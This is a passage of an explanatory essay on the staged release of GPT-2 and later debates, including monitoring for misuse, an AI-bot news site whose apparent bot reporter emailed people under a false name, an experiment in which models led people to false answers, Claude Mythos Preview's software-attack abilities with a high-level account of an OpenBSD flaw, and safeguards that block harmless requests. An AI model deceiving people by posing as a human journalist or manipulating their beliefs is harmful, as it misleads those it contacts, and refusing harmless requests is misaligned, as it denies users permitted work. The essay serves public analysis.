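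This method could detect amateurs who discussed their plans in public but not a competent group that said nothing, as OpenAI admitted. OpenAI divided possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and said it could not devote much effort to the top tier, which includes state-backed groups. It also mentioned, without details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Howard had thought a foreign government was the most likely source of serious misuse, and that was where the monitoring was weakest. A search for plans and code would also miss the generated text itself, which readers in the Cornell study did not recognise as machine-written.

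Even perfect monitoring would have left a difficulty. If GPT-2 was harmless, nobody should have seen much misuse by November. If it was dangerous and the delay worked, nobody should have seen much either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how little such a finding can settle:

odds after = odds before × P(no misuse seen | harmless) ÷ P(no misuse seen | dangerous but delayed)

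If the first probability were 95% and the second 80%, someone who began at even odds would end up only 54% confident that the model was harmless. The two probabilities are invented but plausible. When OpenAI reported its finding, its full model had been public for less than a day.

The intermediate releases are more informative than the headline finding. The 774-million-parameter model had been available since August, readers found its stories about as credible as the full model's, and anyone could fine-tune it. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of the full model was available too. Spammers could have used either one, yet no misuse turned up. This suggests that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, at least in the hands of people OpenAI could observe. The evidence is only moderate, because less than three months had passed and building a new tool into a spam operation takes time.

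The copies also shorten the delay that OpenAI can claim. OpenAI withheld its full model for almost nine months, but a comparable one was public after about six. Well-funded laboratories were delayed less, perhaps by close to the month or two that Lipton had predicted, though nobody knows when the private groups finished. Part of the delay also depended on the goodwill of other developers, including Leahy, who might have fixed his model if he had kept working on it.

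Solaiman and colleagues concluded that a staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills and resources. OpenAI had been monitoring this group, and in nine months it had found hardly anyone who could have done much with the full model.

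## How the decision has been judged since 2020

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that training a model of GPT-2's class now cost around $20 and that much larger models were openly available. He was recommending an essay by Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

GPT-2 no longer worries anyone, but people still disagree about OpenAI's decision to withhold it. Some call it a false alarm that makes later warnings harder to believe. Westemeier (2026), a student newspaper columnist, wrote that "the feared apocalypse never arrived" and compared the model to a phone's autocomplete. Others consider the decision useful practice for handling stronger models. CSET, looking back on 2019, called the discussion OpenAI had started "a step in the right direction". Clark thinks OpenAI predicted the right misuses but expected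 them much too soon.

### Clark's second thoughts

In *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark reviewed the misuses OpenAI had listed. He wrote that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. He added that OpenAI had missed the most disruptive use, which was people filling the web with low-grade text to make money.

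Clark thought OpenAI had made a mistake by imagining abusers as skilled as its own staff. They had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and he doubted that even intelligence agencies had many people with them. Abuse became common only once companies offered models through simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. That fits what OpenAI saw in 2019, when the people discussing misuse on forums knew little about machine learning.

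He also regretted that OpenAI had offered so little evidence. It had warned about impersonation without running an experiment on it, and he thought only the research on fake news articles had added facts to the debate.

Clark suspected that the slow release had encouraged other groups to build similar models. If OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, he wrote, fewer people would have wanted to "prove us wrong". He cited Salesforce's CTRL, OpenGPT-2 and GROVER. GROVER is an odd choice, because its makers had followed OpenAI's example and held back their larger versions. Fewer replications would also not have meant fewer people with a model like GPT-2, because anyone could have used the original if OpenAI had published the weights.

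His last lesson was about cost. He took a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and doubled it to be safe. He then did the same with his own estimate of $250 for 2024:

$100,000 ÷ $500 = 200

Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes so much cheaper in five years. That is a good argument against withholding such a model permanently, but OpenAI had only hoped to gain some time.

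The experience made Clark wary of regulation. He wrote that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, halt development worldwide or set up new agencies, because governments rarely give back the powers they acquire. He stood by one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the effects of AI and measure what it can do. He admitted that if AI keeps improving as he expects, strong regulation may be necessary.

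The GPT-2 case is only limited evidence for this wariness. OpenAI's forecast was premature, but the company lifted its own restriction within nine months. A licensing law based on an equally premature forecast would be much harder to undo.

### Publication norms after GPT-2

CSET acknowledged that AI researchers had not agreed on firm publication norms in 2019. The largest labs changed their habits anyway, for mixed reasons.

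OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and has never published its weights. It began selling access over the internet that June, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model. OpenAI pointed out that it could cut off customers who abused a service but could not recall published weights. It also said that the income would help pay for research and that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. Withholding the weights now served both safety and profit, so outsiders could no longer tell which was OpenAI's reason for doing it, a problem much like the one EFF had warned about in 2019.

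By 2024 a company could withhold a model with little fuss. Microsoft announced VALL-E 2, which imitates a voice from a three-second recording, and said it had "no plans" to offer the model to the public. Clark expected somebody else to use the same capability soon, because showing that something is possible sometimes spreads it more than publishing the research does. Howard had made nearly the same point about GPT-2.

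The rehearsal therefore only partly worked. Labs became used to withholding models, but they did not agree on a rule for when to do so or what to disclose in exchange.

### The Wire by Acutus

Machine-written news did become widespread. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the ratings company NewsGuard was tracking more than 3,700 AI spam news sites by August 2026, up from 277 in June 2023. Much of this resembles the money-making filler Clark described. One site, The Wire by Acutus, came closer to what OpenAI had feared because its apparent purpose was to influence politics.

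In April 2026 a reporter named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen would accept only written answers, and the email already contained the article's full title. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly a program.

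Johnston ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It rated 69% of them as entirely machine-generated, another 28% as partly so, and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detectors can wrongly flag human writing, but a few such errors would hardly matter when nearly every article is flagged. Johnston also had evidence from the site's code, which any visitor's browser downloads. It included an editor's form with a "Generate Story Draft" button and a box for questions that the "AI interviewer" should ask.

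The site also exposed its editing records. A program reviewed each draft and flagged problems, and the corrections to a typical article took 44 seconds from first to last. Someone usually published the article about ten seconds later. The program had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them anyway.

When Piper tried GPT-2 in 2019, she warned that its quotations were invented. The news site Acutus seems to have taken many of its quotations from existing web pages and collected others by email. A Harvard Business School professor said publicly that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with people he took to be independent journalists. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* (2026) said the bots used fake bylines, but Johnston found no bylines on the site, and the false name was on the email instead.

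It is less certain who was behind the site. Johnston suspected Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, because its president had promoted Acutus articles and the coverage often suited the firm's clients. One client was a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z. Johnston inferred from this that the fund might be paying for Acutus, but he had no record of a payment, and Futurism called the links to OpenAI "circumstantial". Plagiarism Today reported that OpenAI and the fund had distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the exposure.

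Acutus resembles what OpenAI forecast, with its misleading articles and invented reporter, but on a much smaller scale. It published fewer than six articles a week, which one busy person could have written, and had almost no readers. In 2019 people on both sides had focused on how little it would cost to produce text, but that text is of little use to a propagandist without an audience. The clearest harm was to the people the bots deceived or pressured. One article named the clients of an AI critic's video firm and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether it would keep working with him.

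A program that talks to people one at a time doesn't need an audience in the same way. In *Import AI 414* (2025), Clark described an experiment in which AI models, particularly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were better than humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers. This supports the old worry about deception more strongly than the Cornell studies of GPT-2, which did not test persuasion. However, the result comes from an experiment and from a far better model than GPT-2.

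### The comparison with Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because it was so good at breaking into software. Within hours, surprisetalk (2026), a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, reposted Slate's 2019 story *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One commenter asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments" like this. Westemeier argued that calling a model too dangerous to release only makes its maker more attractive to customers and governments.

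| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | cheap, deceptive text | attacks on software |
| Evidence at the start | selected samples, a list of possible misuses | working attacks on real software, most details secret |
| Withheld | weights of the larger models | all public access |
| Early access | reporters at demonstrations, later four universities | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
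| Public release | the full model, after almost nine months | a successor with safeguards, after nine weeks |

The cases differ most in their evidence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a working attack by morning. Clark had noticed that GPT-2 was too hard for most would-be abusers to use, an obstacle that Mythos Preview removes.

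Some of the claims were specific enough for outsiders to check. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers exchanging data number the bytes they send, and OpenBSD compared those numbers by subtracting one from the other. The subtraction gives the wrong sign if the numbers are about two billion apart. An attacker could send a number that OpenBSD treated as both below one limit and above a higher one. OpenBSD would then run code that should have been unreachable, and crash. Anthropic's team found this flaw and several dozen others in a thousand runs of the model, for under $20,000.

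Westemeier overlooked examples like this one in writing that Anthropic had given the public no proof of the model's power. But more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Carlini and colleagues kept the details secret and acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports so that readers can later confirm that nobody altered them. They also had contractors review 198 reports, and the contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found "a step up over previous frontier models", according to a summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI had no comparable evidence about misuse in February 2019.

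Westemeier's better objection draws on a test by AISLE, an AI security firm. AISLE showed eight small, cheap models the code behind Anthropic's published examples, and by Westemeier's account all eight spotted the flaws. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. The test suggests that more models can find flaws than Anthropic implied. However, AISLE's models received short extracts containing the flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. Recognising a flaw is also easier than building an attack with it, and Mythos Preview had improved most at building attacks.

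Anthropic's delay also had a more practical purpose than OpenAI's. EFF had objected in 2019 that no company could repair the public's readiness to believe false text, but companies can repair software. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that maintain it, with up to $100 million in credit for using the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members and reported that about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Anthropic said that checking and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. Willison (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing, which restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, "sounds necessary to me".

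Anthropic's next actions gave the sceptics stronger grounds for doubt. On 2 June it said it had not yet built the highly robust safeguards that a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards pass requests on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic had tuned them to be overcautious, so they also blocked some harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from a handful of users to a public version. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous.

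The two statements are hard to reconcile when made in the same week, though they don't quite contradict each other, because a crude safeguard may be good enough if it blocks too much. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. In a draft announcement that leaked before April, the company described the model as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

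In mid-June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Selling access lets a company withdraw a model after release, which nobody could have done with GPT-2 once its weights were public.

Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement. Its latest versions, from 9 November, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has the safeguards, while organisations working on computer security or biomedicine must apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams.

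The charge of marketing is partly right. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* (2026) called the government's intervention "a coup for the AI industry", because buyers will pay more for something officials consider too powerful to sell. But a warning can be both good advertising and true. GPT-2's history shows that a lab can sincerely overestimate a model. That is a reason to ask for evidence, and Anthropic supplied a good deal of it.

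There is also little sign that GPT-2 stopped people from listening to AI labs. Some of the world's largest software companies joined Anthropic's project, and the government reacted more drastically than the company wanted. Even Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" (Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, 2026). He worried more about competitors who might not show any. The lost credibility is easiest to find among commenters and columnists, and the Hacker News commenter who mocked OpenAI's warnings also said they loved its coding tool.

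### Piper on trusting OpenAI

Kelsey Piper does not appear to have written again about whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2. She has written a good deal about a related problem, how far to trust what AI labs say about themselves.

In May 2024, still at Vox, Piper reported that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the equity provision. Piper then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this.

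In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper* (2024), Piper told Patrick McKenzie that many journalists had treated OpenAI's talk of transforming the world as ordinary company hype. She took it seriously, and so examined OpenAI more closely than other technology companies. She had not simply become more alarmed about AI, and told McKenzie that most people were by then making stronger claims about it than she would endorse. At The Argument, the magazine she later joined, she has continued to reject the idea that progress is stalling. The subtitle of Piper (2025), *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reads in part "AI isn’t going away or even slowing down".

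The exit agreements matter to the GPT-2 debate because Amanda Askell had defended the 2019 decision partly by saying that OpenAI was open about its reasons. Outsiders can judge a lab's reasons better if former employees are free to dispute them. Piper said that everyone she spoke to who had left OpenAI in the previous seven or eight years had faced this pressure, and that period covers the whole GPT-2 episode. A former employee who thought the warning was hype, or that OpenAI had later become careless, might have had to give up a fortune to say so. Former employees' silence is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's public account was complete.
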